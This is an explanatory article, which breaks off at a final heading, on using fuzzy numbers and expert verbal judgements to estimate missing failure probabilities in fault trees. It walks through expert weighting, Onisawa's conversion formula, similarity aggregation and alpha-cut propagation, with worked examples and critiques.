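# Fuzzy-logic elicitation of expert judgement for risk parameters without failure data

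## What is fuzzy elicitation, and what gap is it meant to fill?

Fuzzy elicitation is a way of estimating risk parameters from expert judgement when there are no failure records to calculate them from. Risk parameters are the inputs to a model of accidents at a chemical plant, in a reactor or on a ship, such as the chance that a valve sticks, a pump stops or an operator misreads a dial. For some of them, no failure data exist. The analyst asks people who know the equipment to describe the chance in words, such as "low" or "fairly high", and replaces each description with a fuzzy number (roughly, a curve showing how well each value on a scale fits the description). The analyst then merges the experts' curves into one and converts the result into a probability.

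The mathematics comes from fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, published in 1965. Safety engineers have used it most often to estimate missing probabilities in fault trees.

### A fault tree with missing numbers

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident down into the simpler failures that could combine to cause it. An engineer might use one to estimate how likely a storage tank is to overflow during a year. The tank overflows if the inlet valve sticks open and nobody cuts off the flow in time. Nobody cuts it off if the high-level alarm fails to sound or the operator misses it. The overflow is the tree's top event, and the failures of the valve, alarm and operator are its basic events. An AND gate joins failures that must both happen, such as the stuck valve and the missing response. An OR gate joins failures when either is enough, such as those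 of the alarm and the operator.

If the basic events are independent, a standard assumption according to Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, the engineer multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the engineer multiplies the probabilities that each failure does not happen and subtracts the product from 1. For example, if the valve fails with probability 0.02, the alarm with 0.05 and the operator with 0.1, the response fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. The tank then overflows with probability 0.02 × 0.145 = 0.0029, or roughly once in 350 years of operation.

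This calculation assumes that the three inputs are known. The valve may be a standard type with decades of maintenance records, but the alarm is a new model, and no one has counted how often operators at this console miss an alarm at night. If the operator's chance of missing an alarm is actually 0.3 instead of 0.1, the chance of an overflow more than doubles, to 0.0067. The engineer can't leave an input out either, because the tree gives no probability for the top event until every basic event has one.

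One reason the figures are missing is that failures are rare. If two hundred valves run for a year without a failure, the yearly failure probability could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is not much help if the true figure might be one in a million. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2018), in *A review of applications of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering*, note that data are also missing in the early stages of design, when engineers have not finished specifying the components, and for new, complex software, which has no history. *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach To Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, a study of failures from corrosion, also lists outdated data among the weaknesses of conventional fault trees, because analysts have to keep updating the figures to match the current state of the system. For example, twenty years of records from a pump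 that moved fresh water are a poor guide once the pump moves brine.

When a component has no failure data of its own, analysts can use data on similar components before turning to experts. Kabir and Papadopoulos describe a method in which the analyst looks up similar components in a reliability database such as OREDA, which pools data on offshore equipment, takes the median failure probability and spreads it by an "error factor" chosen by the analyst. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 3, the estimate ranges from about 0.0003 to 0.003. This method adds uncertainty because the similar component is not the one being analysed. Only when data are too scarce even for similar components do analysts use fuzzy elicitation, which draws on people who know the system, its operating environment and its quirks.

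### Words as fuzzy numbers

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary, so a number is either greater than 1 or it isn't. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, pointed out that people often reason with classes that lack such a boundary, such as tall men or numbers "much greater than 1". Zadeh proposed a membership function that gives each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For numbers much greater than 1, the paper suggests grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. Zadeh acknowledged that the choice of function is subjective. Someone else could give 10 a grade of 0.4, and nothing in the theory would show that this was wrong.

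A fuzzy number describes a vague quantity with a membership function. Safety analysts mostly draw the function as a triangle (a, b, c), whose grade rises in a straight line from 0 at a to 1 at b and falls back to 0 at c. The other common shape is the trapezoid (a, b, c, d), whose flat top means that every value between b and c fits completely, with a grade of 1.

Suppose the analyst defines "low" as the triangle (0, 0.2, 0.4). The value 0.2 then fits the word perfectly and gets a grade of 1. The values 0.1 and 0.3 lie halfway down the two sides and get 0.5, while 0.35 gets 0.25. Values of 0.4 or more get 0, meaning they are not low at all. The grade of a value x is x/0.2 from 0 to 0.2 and (0.4 − x)/0.2 from 0.2 to 0.4.

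An alpha-cut of the same triangle is the set of all values whose grade is at least a chosen level, alpha. For "low", the cut at alpha = 0.5 is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.25 it widens to the interval from 0.05 to 0.35, and at 1 it shrinks to the single value 0.2. In general it runs from 0.2 × alpha to 0.4 − 0.2 × alpha. The intervals for all values of alpha together contain the same information as the curve, and analysts often find them easier to calculate with because they can do ordinary arithmetic on the endpoints.

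Zadeh used the term "linguistic variable" for a quantity whose values are words. Here the variable is the chance that the alarm fails, and the expert picks its value from a fixed list of words, the linguistic scale. Kabir and Papadopoulos give a typical scale of seven words, from "very low" to "very high". On that scale "low" is the triangle (0.05, 0.2, 0.35), "fairly low" is (0.2, 0.35, 0.5), and each later word peaks 0.15 higher than the one before. Neighbouring words overlap, so a value of 0.25 is "low" to a grade of about 0.67 and "fairly low" to a grade of about 0.33. Kabir and Papadopoulos leave users to draw the triangles for their own systems, and warn that results may differ between users.

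A "low" chance of failure with its peak at 0.2 may look odd, since an alarm that failed one time in five would be a scandal. In many studies, however, the scale from 0 to 1 does not measure probability. It measures failure possibility, and the analyst derives a much smaller probability from it in a later step, usually with a formula by the Japanese engineer Takehisa Onisawa. (Other studies do draw their triangles directly on the probability scale, and the two practices are easy to confuse.)

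Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, explains the difference between possibility and probability with a man called Hans. Hans could easily eat three eggs for breakfast, so the possibility is 1, but the probability that he does so is only 0.1. Possibilities also need not add up to 1. Those that Zadeh lists for breakfasts of one to eight eggs add up to 6.

### How the method reached safety engineering

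Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 with pattern recognition and communication in mind, rather than accidents. In a three-part article of 1975, he developed the linguistic variable, which takes words as values. Risk analysts took notice early. In *Fuzzy Set Concepts for Risk Assessment*, a 1976 working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Shinohara distinguished uncertainty that comes from randomness from uncertainty that comes from ambiguity. He observed that analysts apply statistical methods even where the source of the uncertainty is not statistical.

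In a 1983 article, Hideo Tanaka and three colleagues introduced fuzzy numbers into fault tree analysis. They replaced the single probability conventionally assigned to each basic event with a fuzzy number, and calculated the probability of the top event as a fuzzy number too. Later reviewers treat the article as the start of the field.

Human errors are harder to tabulate than valve failures because they depend so much on circumstances. To estimate them, Onisawa (1986), in *Performance Shaping Factors modelling using human error possibility and Fuzzy integrals*, introduced "error possibility", a fuzzy set based on a mean error rate and its lower and upper bounds. The model covered five influences on the operator: adequacy of the equipment, environment, personality, fatigue and attitude. Onisawa tested it with four types of experiment on a microcomputer and reported that it estimated the likelihood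 of error well, though these tasks were quite different from work in a control room during an emergency. Onisawa (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Fuzzy Reliability Analysis*, added a "failure possibility" for technical components, so that a single analysis could cover both operator and machine. The formula for converting possibility into probability came from the same line of work.

The method then spread widely. Kabir and Papadopoulos cite fuzzy fault trees for oil and gas pipelines, nuclear plants, aircraft engines, water tunnels, and the cooling system of a marine diesel engine. They also cite uses of fuzzy numbers in other risk analysis tools, including failure mode and effects analysis (a table that ranks the ways each part can fail) and event trees, which trace what may happen after something goes wrong. Fuzzy numbers are still used most often in fault trees.

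Interest has continued since. Cebi, Kahraman and colleagues analysed publications from 1977 to 2024 in the Scopus database in *A Bibliometric and Trend Analysis on Fuzzy Risk Assessment*. *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing* (2024) applies the approach to marine operations. In *Hybrid Tw-Based Integrated FFT-FBN Approach for System Reliability Analysis*, Singh and Kumar (2025) combine a fuzzy fault tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events influence one another's probabilities, and use experts' verbal judgements where failure data are imprecise or unavailable.

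The number of publications is a poor guide to how solid the method is. Four decades after Tanaka's article, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) wrote in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* that they knew of no earlier fuzzy approach that rigorously defined the fuzzy probability of system failure. A year later, Dang and colleagues wrote that definitions in the field were often unclear or ad hoc, and that results based on them were not an acceptable basis for safety-critical decisions. Their criticism and remedy concern the calculation that combines fuzzy numbers up the fault tree. They take the fuzzy numbers at the bottom of the tree as given, so a rigorous calculation can still start from a bad expert judgement.

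### Why advocates want words

One argument for fuzzy elicitation is that words suit experts better than numbers. Karwowski and Mital (1986), in *Potential Applications of Fuzzy Sets in Industrial Safety Engineering*, hold that asking for numerical estimates pushes people into a way of thinking that takes more mental effort and leaves them more open to bias. A foreman who would readily call the chance of a missed alarm "fairly low" might hesitate to choose between 0.01 and 0.03. Fakhravar (2020), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment Using Fuzzy Theory*, argues that because risk assessment depends on human experts, who communicate in words, the analyst needs a model that accepts words. Experiments are needed to establish whether experts actually judge better in words. Karwowski and Mital acknowledge that the meaning of such words is usually vague and that numbers to match them may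 be hard to find.

The second theme is precision. If an analyst assigns 0.004 to a basic event that nobody has ever observed, the number looks like a measurement. A triangular fuzzy number shows the uncertainty, and Kabir and Papadopoulos see the freedom to consider a broad range of values as the main advantage of fuzzy data. This is a good argument against single values, but it does not by itself favour fuzzy numbers, because analysts can also state probabilities as ranges. Dang and colleagues list probability intervals and a Bayesian treatment, in which the uncertain input has its own probability distribution, as alternatives. In a widely studied version of the fuzzy method, the analyst reduces each fuzzy number to a single value before the fault tree calculation, and Dang and colleagues note that the result includes no measure of uncertainty about the whole system.

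The most ambitious claim is that vagueness is a distinct kind of uncertainty and needs its own mathematics. Zadeh argued for this in 1978 using the sentence "John is young". On his curve for "young", the age of 28 has a grade of about 0.7. He postulated that, for a listener who knows only this sentence, 0.7 is also the degree to which it is *possible* that John is 28. Fuzzy elicitation depends on the same postulate. The expert says that the chance of failure is "low", the analyst looks up the curve for "low", and the grade of each value on the curve becomes the possibility that this value is the right one. The theory also assumes that people combine possibilities in the way that fuzzy sets combine. Zadeh wrote that this could not yet be proved and that much empirical work remained. Probabilists have disputed the need for a second measure of uncertainty ever since.

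Kabir and Papadopoulos make a more modest case in their review. They argue that early in a design, when data are scarcest, even a rough analysis can show engineers which parts of a system deserve attention, and that engineers should repeat the analysis once real data arrive. They write that fuzzy logic allows the analysis to go ahead with uncertain data, but does not make a result more accurate where there was no accuracy to begin with.

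## How are experts' words turned into a failure probability?

The standard procedure turns a group of experts' judgements into a probability for each basic event that has no failure record of its own. Bakbaki, Nabhani and colleagues (2018) used it in *Failure Occurrence Probability Assessment of Claus Furnace Package in Sulfur Recovery Unit* to estimate how likely a burner at an oil refinery was to shut down. The burner belongs to a unit that recovers sulfur from acid gas, and a shutdown can lead to a toxic release, fire or explosion. The fault tree had 32 basic events. Published failure rates covered 28 of them, although the team regarded eight of the resulting figures as highly uncertain. The team had no usable rates for the other four, which included a plugged check valve on an air line. Four experts judged all 32 events in words.

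Suppose the same four people judge the high-level alarm on the storage tank, the new model on which nobody has data. Two call the possibility that it fails to sound "low", and two call it "fairly low", one step higher on the scale. The analyst has to turn these four answers into one number.

### Choosing and weighting the experts

Panels vary a good deal in size. Bakbaki and colleagues interviewed four people: a supervisor, a chief engineer, a technician and an engineer. *Analyzing human factors affecting severe maternal morbidity (SMM) using fuzzy Bayesian network*, a study of human errors behind life-threatening complications of pregnancy, drew on eighteen experts in two cities. For choosing experts, Bakbaki and colleagues refer to criteria from the risk analyst Roger Cooke and colleagues, which are based on publications, recommendations from other experts and experience of similar studies.

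The analyst next decides how much weight to give each expert's opinion. Bakbaki and colleagues award points for job title, from 1 (operator) to 5 (chief engineer); experience, from 1 (under six years) to 5 (over thirty); education, from 1 (school) to 5 (doctorate); and age, from 1 (under thirty) to 4 (over fifty). An expert's weight is their points divided by the panel's total, which here is 48.

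| Expert | Title | Experience | Education | Age | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor (4) | 20–30 years (4) | Bachelor's (3) | 40–50 (3) | 14 | 0.292 |
| 2 | Chief engineer (5) | 10–19 years (3) | Master's (4) | 30–39 (2) | 14 | 0.292 |
| 3 | Technician (2) | 6–9 years (2) | Master's (4) | 30–39 (2) | 10 | 0.208 |
| 4 | Engineer (3) | Under 6 years (1) | Master's (4) | 30–39 (2) | 10 | 0.208 |

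These weights come from each expert's CV and stay the same for every basic event, whether the question concerns a blower or a pipe. Weighting experts this way is common. *Fuzzy Bayesian Network-Bow-Tie Analysis of Gas Leakage during Biomass Gasification* uses age, education, years of service and professional position, and the maternal morbidity study uses education and position.

### The scale and the answers

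Each expert picks a word from a fixed scale. Bakbaki and colleagues offer six:

- "very low": (0, 0, 0.2)
- "low": (0, 0.2, 0.4)
- "fairly low": (0.2, 0.4, 0.6)
- "fairly high": (0.4, 0.6, 0.8)
- "high": (0.6, 0.8, 1)
- "very high": (0.8, 1, 1)

The peaks are 0.2 apart, and each word's range overlaps only with those of its neighbours. The scale has no middle word, so an expert who would have said "medium" has to choose a higher or lower one.

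Bakbaki and colleagues justify using six words by citing the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing made "seven plus or minus two" famous. Yazdi and Kabir, in *A Fuzzy Bayesian Network approach for Risk Analysis in Process Industries*, use seven words for an ethylene line at a chemical plant, arguing similarly that people can handle between five and nine. *Quantitative risk estimation of CNG station by using fuzzy bayesian networks* also uses seven, for a compressed natural gas station, and the maternal morbidity study uses five. Arguments about how many words an expert can keep apart don't help the analyst decide whether "low" should peak at 0.2 or 0.05.

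Collecting the answers takes little effort. Yazdi and Kabir emailed their experts a questionnaire, and Bakbaki and colleagues held interviews that produced 128 words, four for each of the 32 basic events. People at the same plant can disagree widely. For all nine events in which a valve failed closed, the technician answered "high" and the engineer answered "low". The triangles for those two words do not overlap.

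### Combining the answers

Most analysts merge the triangles with a weighted sum. They multiply each expert's triangle by that expert's weight and add the results corner by corner. For the alarm, suppose that the supervisor and the chief engineer said "low" and that the technician and the engineer said "fairly low". The first pair has a combined weight of 0.583 and the second pair 0.417, so the corners of the merged triangle are:

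- left: 0.583 × 0 + 0.417 × 0.2 = 0.083
- peak: 0.583 × 0.2 + 0.417 × 0.4 = 0.283
- right: 0.583 × 0.4 + 0.417 × 0.6 = 0.483

The merged triangle is (0.083, 0.283, 0.483). It lies between "low" and "fairly low", slightly closer to "low" because the two senior people chose that word.

The merged triangle is also exactly as wide as the triangle for either word. A weighted sum always has the weighted average of the experts' widths, so disagreement never widens it. For seven of the nine refinery valves, the supervisor and the chief engineer both said "fairly low", and the merged triangle was about (0.24, 0.44, 0.64). Anyone who saw only this triangle would think that all four experts more or less agreed on "fairly low". In the extreme case, if two equally weighted experts answer "very low" and "very high", their merged triangle is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), which is half as wide as the triangle for "low"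 and peaks at a value that neither expert considered possible.

Yazdi and Kabir use the weighted sum but list several other rules for merging the experts' judgements, including similarity aggregation, which accounts for how much the experts agree. They report that nobody has a way to show that one rule is better than another.

### From a triangle to a score

The analyst now reduces the triangle to a single number, the possibility score. The usual choice is the centroid, the point on the horizontal axis at which a cardboard cut-out of the curve would balance. Mathematically, it is the integral of x times the membership grade, divided by the integral of the grade. For a triangle (a, b, c) this simplifies to (a + b + c)/3, so the alarm's score is

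(0.083 + 0.283 + 0.483)/3 = 0.283.

For a trapezoid (a, b, c, d), the centroid is (c² + d² + cd − a² − b² − ab) / (3(c + d − a − b)).

The alarm's triangle is symmetrical, so its centroid is at its peak. The two differ in an asymmetrical triangle. The triangle for "very low" peaks at 0 but has its centroid at 0.067, which matters later because a score of exactly 0 would mean the failure could never happen.

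A triangle half as wide, with the same peak, would also score 0.283. The score depends heavily on the defuzzifier. The area defuzzification technique, which Bakbaki and colleagues use, would give the alarm a score of only 0.061.

### Onisawa's formula

The analyst still has to convert the possibility score into a probability, usually with Onisawa's formula. If s is the possibility score, the probability P is

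P = 10^(−K), where K = 2.301 × ∛((1 − s)/s).

A score of 0 gets a probability of 0. The alarm's score s is 0.283, so (1 − s)/s is 0.717/0.283 = 2.53. The cube root of 2.53 is 1.36, so K is 3.135 and P is about 0.00073, or one failure in roughly 1,400.

The formula is easier to understand in another form. The number 2.301 is the logarithm of 200 to base 10, so 10 to the power −2.301 is 1/200, or 0.005. The formula therefore amounts to

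P = 0.005 ^ ∛((1 − s)/s).

When s is 0.5, the ratio (1 − s)/s is 1 and P is 0.005. The exponent is greater than 1 for lower scores, so P shrinks quickly, and less than 1 for higher scores, so P rises towards 1.

Applied to the refinery scale, with the centroid as the score, the formula gives each word a probability. These are the results when all the experts choose the same word:

| Word | Possibility score | Probability |
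|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.067 | 0.0000028 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.00022 |
| Fairly low | 0.4 | 0.0023 |
| Fairly high | 0.6 | 0.0098 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.036 |
| Very high | 0.933 | 0.11 |

Equal steps between words on the scale produce unequal changes in probability. The probability rises by a factor of almost 80 from "very low" to "low", about 10 from "low" to "fairly low", and 3 or 4 at each step after that. Even if every expert answers "very high", the probability is only about one in nine. For the refinery valves, the technician's "high" gives a probability 160 times that of the engineer's "low".

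The 0.00073 might be the chance that the alarm fails each time the tank fills too far, or the chance that it fails at some point during a year. Neither the word "low" nor the formula shows which is meant. Purba, Lu and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach for Fault Tree Analysis Combining Probabilistic Method with Fuzzy*, define the output as the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, which suggests the first meaning. Bakbaki and colleagues report the burner's shutdown probability per year. The analyst has to state the period or occasion in the question so that all the experts answer with the same one in mind.

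### Where the formula comes from

Onisawa's function originally ran in the opposite direction, from a rate to a possibility. *An Approach to Failure Analysis Using Fuzzy Unreliability* (Onisawa and Sugeno, 1985) proposed a fuzzy "likelihood of failure" to replace the failure rate in conventional fault trees. The error possibility that Onisawa introduced a year later started from a known error rate. Onisawa's 1988 paper on sensitivity analysis also started from a rate, then adjusted the resulting possibility for conditions such as the operator's stress.

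Purba and colleagues give the function itself, which they take from another paper that Onisawa published in 1988, on human reliability:

s = 1 / (1 + (k × log(1/P))³), where k = 1/2.301.

They print k as 2.301, but their own version of the reverse formula works only if k is 1/2.301. At P = 0.005, log(1/P) is 2.301, so the term in the inner brackets is 1 and s is one half. Solving the equation for P gives the formula that analysts use today.

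Reversing the function takes only trivial algebra, but it changes how the function is used. Onisawa used it to express a rate that was already known, at least roughly, as a degree of possibility. Analysts now use it to produce a rate when they have none, starting from a score based entirely on words. Researchers have combined fuzzy sets with expert elicitation since at least 1997, when Lin and Wang did so for the basic events of a robot drilling system, as *Fuzzy fault tree analysis of oil and gas leakage* recounts. For the reversed formula, Purba and colleagues cite Pan and Wang's 2007 study of failures in bridge construction, while Yazdi and Kabir credit a 1990 paper by Onisawa.

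One of the function's three ingredients is a logarithm, which comes from an old idea in psychology that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. On this view, failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 feel equally spaced, so a function that translates rates into human judgements should space them equally.

The anchor of 0.005 comes from human error rates. According to Purba and colleagues, Onisawa's constant represents a "safety criterion" that takes account of the lowest bound on error rates and the error rate in routine tasks. Estimates for routine tasks range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which includes 0.005, so a possibility of one half corresponds to an error rate for routine work. That is a reasonable reference point for an operator who misses an alarm, but Bakbaki and colleagues apply it to a blocked pipe and a blower that stops, where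 its relevance is much less clear.

The cube root has no such explanation, and Bakbaki and colleagues, Purba and colleagues, and Yazdi and Kabir all use it without giving a reason. Some root is clearly useful, because without one a unanimous "low" would come out at 0.005 to the fourth power, less than one in a billion. But a square root would also avoid such a tiny result, putting "low" at 0.000025, about a ninth of the figure in the table.

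### Giving more weight to experts who agree

Weights based on the experts' biographies don't take their answers into account. Hsu and Chen (1996), in *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making*, proposed a method that also considers how well each answer agrees with the others. They developed it for group decisions rather than failure analysis, but safety analysts have since adopted it, usually under the name similarity aggregation. For the alarm, it works as follows.

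1. **Pairwise agreement.** For each pair of experts, the analyst divides the area that their two curves share by the total area that the curves cover. Identical answers score 1. "Low" and "fairly low" share a small triangle between 0.2 and 0.4 with an area of 0.05. Each word has an area of 0.2, so together they cover 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the agreement is 0.05/0.35 = 0.14.
2. **Average agreement.** The analyst averages each expert's agreement with the other three. The supervisor agrees completely with the chief engineer and at 0.14 with each of the other two, for an average of 0.43. In an even split like this one, all four experts have the same average.
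3. **Relative agreement.** The analyst divides each average by the sum of the averages. Here everyone gets 0.25.
4. **Mixing.** The final weight is β × (biographical weight) + (1 − β) × (relative agreement), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst picks. With β = 0.5, the senior pair get 0.271 each and the junior pair 0.229 each.
5. **Weighted sum.** The analyst merges the triangles as before, but with the new weights. The result is (0.092, 0.292, 0.492), which has a score of 0.292 and a probability of 0.00081.

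In this case the method hardly changes the answer. It pulls the weights towards equality, and the probability moves from 0.00073 to 0.00081.

The method does not determine β. Hsu and Chen set it to 0.4 in their worked example, for a case in which an expert's importance matters more than agreement. But β multiplies importance in their formula, so 0.4 gives agreement more weight.

The method has much more effect on a lone dissenter. Suppose three experts say that the possibility of the alarm failing is "low", and the technician, with a biographical weight of 0.208, says "high". The triangles for "low" and "high" do not overlap, so the technician's agreement with everyone else is 0. The weight of the dissenting answer then depends heavily on the rule:

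| Rule | Technician's weight | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical weights only | 0.208 | 0.325 | 0.0012 |
| Hsu and Chen, β = 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.263 | 0.00057 |
| Hsu and Chen, β = 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.00022 |

With β = 0.5, the technician's warning counts for half as much as before. With β = 0, it has no effect, so the probability is the same as if all four had said "low".

Hsu and Chen intended something like this, since they list among their method's properties that an estimate far from the others should matter less. But they would not have allowed the calculation above, because their method requires the experts' curves to overlap. In their example, one expert estimates a quantity at 1 to 4 and another at 7 to 10, so an average between 4 and 7 would be unacceptable to both. When the curves don't overlap, Hsu and Chen have the experts discuss the question, gather more information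 and revise their estimates using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's responses in between.

Chen (1998), a different Chen at the same Taiwanese university, drops this safeguard in *Aggregating Fuzzy Opinions in the Group Decision-Making Environment* because the Delphi rounds take a lot of time. Chen instead measures the agreement between two fuzzy numbers as 1 minus the average distance between their corresponding corners. On this measure "low" and "high" agree to a degree of 0.4, so the dissenting technician keeps more influence. If biography and agreement count equally, the technician's weight is 0.176 and the alarm's failure probability is 0.00094.

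A distance measure also makes finer distinctions. On the refinery scale, words two or more steps apart do not overlap, so Hsu and Chen's measure treats "fairly high" and "very high" as equally far from "low", whereas Chen's treats "very high" as farther away. The drawback is that the calculation now goes ahead however far apart the experts are. In Chen's example, three experts give estimates of 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10, and the merged estimate runs from 3.64 to 6.64. This overlaps only slightly with the first expert's range and not at all with the third's, which is the kind of result that Hsu and Chen wanted to prevent.

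Some methods still give more weight to experts who agree with the group. *Measuring and optimizing the urban community resilience against public health emergencies*, a study of Nanjing, weights each expert by how close their rating is to the group's mean.

If the experts reach their views independently and each makes occasional mistakes, an answer far from the rest is more likely to be a mistake, and reducing its weight improves the estimate. Independence is doubtful at a single plant, though. Three engineers may agree because they learned about the alarm from the same manual, while the technician may be the only person who has opened its casing and found the sensor fouled. The formula gives less weight to both blunders and inside knowledge, since either can appear as an isolated triangle at one end of the scale. It treats a lone optimist the same way, but in a safety analysis ignoring a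 warning is usually worse than ignoring a reassurance. Hsu and Chen's insistence on further discussion therefore seems more valuable than their arithmetic. Without that discussion, similarity aggregation hides disagreement about the events the experts most need to discuss.

### Should rank and age count?

The case for biographical weights is mostly practical. Hsu and Chen argue that a good method should account for some people in a group being more important or more experienced than others. Points for rank and service do this in a way that anyone can check, and they require no test questions with known answers, which are hard to find where data are scarce.

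Experience can help, but the points measure it badly. Title, experience and age all tend to rise with time served, so the scheme counts seniority up to three times, and these three categories supply 14 of the 19 available points. An operator in their mid-fifties with 25 years at the console and no education beyond school gets 1 point for title, 4 for experience, 1 for education and 4 for age, a total of 10. The engineer on the refinery panel, with a master's degree and less than six years of experience, also gets 10. If the question is how often people at that console miss an alarm at night, most analysts would surely prefer the operator's judgement. If the same panel also has to judge corrosion in a pipe, the engineer might deserve more weight, but the scheme gives each expert the same weight for every question.

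Yazdi and Kabir object that averaging points for experience, tenure and education is not objective enough. They replace it with a fuzzy version of the analytic hierarchy process, in which someone compares the experts two at a time, states how much more important one is than the other, and calculates weights from all the comparisons. This allows finer distinctions than a points table, but it is still subjective because somebody has to judge how much better one expert is than another. A real test of the weights would be whether the experts with high weights make better estimates, which Bakbaki and colleagues do not check. In structured probabilistic elicitation, analysts can set the weights by how well each expert scores on seed questions, to which the analysts already know the answers.

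When the experts nearly agree, the weights make little difference. With equal weights, the alarm's probability would be 0.00089 instead of 0.00073. If the senior pair had said "fairly low" and the junior pair "low", it would be 0.0011. But if only the chief engineer had said "fairly low" instead of "low", with the weights unchanged, the probability would have nearly doubled, to 0.0014.

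## How is a fuzzy judgement carried through a fault tree?

The analyst can keep each judgement as a fuzzy probability (a fuzzy number on the probability scale) without first converting it to a single probability. Calculating with the whole curves up to the top event then gives a curve for the probability of the accident.

Possibility scores can't be multiplied as probabilities can. Under Onisawa's formula, two independent failures with a possibility score of 0.5 each have a probability of 0.005 each, so the probability that both happen is 0.000025. If the analyst multiplies the scores first and then converts the product, 0.25, the result is 0.00048, about 19 times the correct value.

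### The extension principle

The extension principle is Zadeh's rule for calculating with fuzzy numbers. To find the grade of a possible result, the analyst considers every combination of inputs that would produce it. Each combination gets the smallest grade among its inputs, on the reasoning that a set of assumptions is only as credible as its least credible member. The result then gets the highest grade among these combinations.

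Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, explain the rule with a small sum. One number is 2 with grade 0.4 or 3 with grade 1, and the other is 5 with grade 1 or 6 with grade 0.6. A total of 8 can come from 2 + 6, with grade 0.4, or from 3 + 5, with grade 1, so 8 gets a grade of 1. A total of 7 can only come from 2 + 5 and gets 0.4, and 9 can only come from 3 + 6 and gets 0.6.

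For a fault tree, the "sum" is the formula that calculates the top event's probability from those of the basic events. Alpha-cuts avoid the need to list every combination of values, which is impossible because each triangle contains infinitely many.

### AND and OR gates, one cut at a time

At an AND gate, the analyst picks a value of alpha, finds the interval for each event, and multiplies the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. For example, suppose two basic events have fuzzy probabilities A = (0.001, 0.002, 0.004) and B = (0.002, 0.003, 0.006). At alpha = 0.5, A runs from 0.0015 to 0.003 and B from 0.0025 to 0.0045, so the gate's output runs from 3.75 to 13.5 in a million.

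| Alpha | A | B | A AND B, in a million | Triangle with the same corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 | 2 to 24 | 2 to 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 to 0.003 | 0.0025 to 0.0045 | 3.75 to 13.5 | 4 to 15 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 6 | 6 |

The result has the corners of a triangle, but its sides are curved. If x is the probability in millionths, the grade is (√(1 + 4x) − 3)/2 for x from 2 to 6 and 2 − √(x/6) for x from 6 to 24. Both curves lie to the left of the straight lines between the corners.

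Many analysts ignore the bend and carry the triangle (2, 6, 24) to the next gate. The error is small with two events but grows with every multiplication. If an AND gate joins four events shaped like A, the upper end of the triangle's cut at 0.5 is about 70% too high. Dang and colleagues observe that these shortcuts generally overestimate the top event's probability. This errs on the safe side, but there is no guarantee of how large the error is.

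An OR gate hardly bends the sides of the triangle when probabilities are this small, because it is close to plain addition, which keeps straight sides straight. The analyst again pairs the two lower values and the two upper values, calculating 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for each pair. For A and B the result runs from 0.002998 to 0.009976, with its peak at 0.004994. At alpha = 0.5 it runs from 0.003996 to 0.007487, and a triangle would give almost exactly the same range.

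### Events that appear more than once

Working upwards gate by gate is correct only if no basic event feeds two branches. Suppose two pumps can each fail on their own (events A and B), and both stop if their shared power supply fails (event C). The system fails if both pumps stop, so the tree is (A OR C) AND (B OR C). With ordinary probabilities of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001, the two OR gates give 0.002998 and 0.003997, and multiplying them gives 0.000012. The correct probability is 0.001006, 84 times as high, because a power failure alone stops both pumps.

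Multiplying at the AND gate assumes that the two branches are independent, but they aren't, because both contain C. For ordinary probabilities, analysts solve this with a binary decision diagram, which represents the tree as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the basic events. Each event appears at most once on any path.

Running the same diagram with fuzzy arithmetic also fails, as Dang and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on fault trees. Their example is a system that fails if v fails or if u and w both fail. The events u and w each have probability 0.5. The probability of v is either 0 or 1, and both values have grade 1. If it is 0, the system fails with probability 0.25, and if it is 1, the system is certain to fail. The fuzzy diagram also returns 0.5 and 0.75, which are impossible. They appear because the probability of v occurs twice in the calculation, and the fuzzy arithmetic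 lets it be 0 in one place and 1 in the other. The paper leaves the general case as an open problem.

A year later Dang and colleagues solved it for the fuzzy numbers that safety analysts use. They proved that an analyst can run any correct program for ordinary fault trees twice, once with every basic event at the lower end of its cut and once with every basic event at the upper end, and the two results are the ends of the top event's cut. Ten values of alpha therefore need twenty runs. For the two pumps, with C = (0.0005, 0.001, 0.002), the top event's fuzzy probability ranges from 0.00050 to 0.00202, with its peak at 0.00101.

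The proof depends on coherence, which means that an extra failure never restores a failed system. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each basic event, and the event happens if its number falls below its probability. Raising a probability can then only add failures. In a tree made of AND and OR gates, extra failures can't prevent the top event, so its probability is lowest when all the input probabilities are lowest and highest when all are highest. The theorem also requires each cut to be a single unbroken interval. Triangles and trapezoids meet this condition, but the example with v does not, because nothing lies between its two values.

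With ten cuts, the method took less than three seconds on most of the trees tested in the 2025 paper. The test set had 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, and each basic event had a triangle that stretched 20% either side of its original probability.

### Arithmetic with the weakest t-norm

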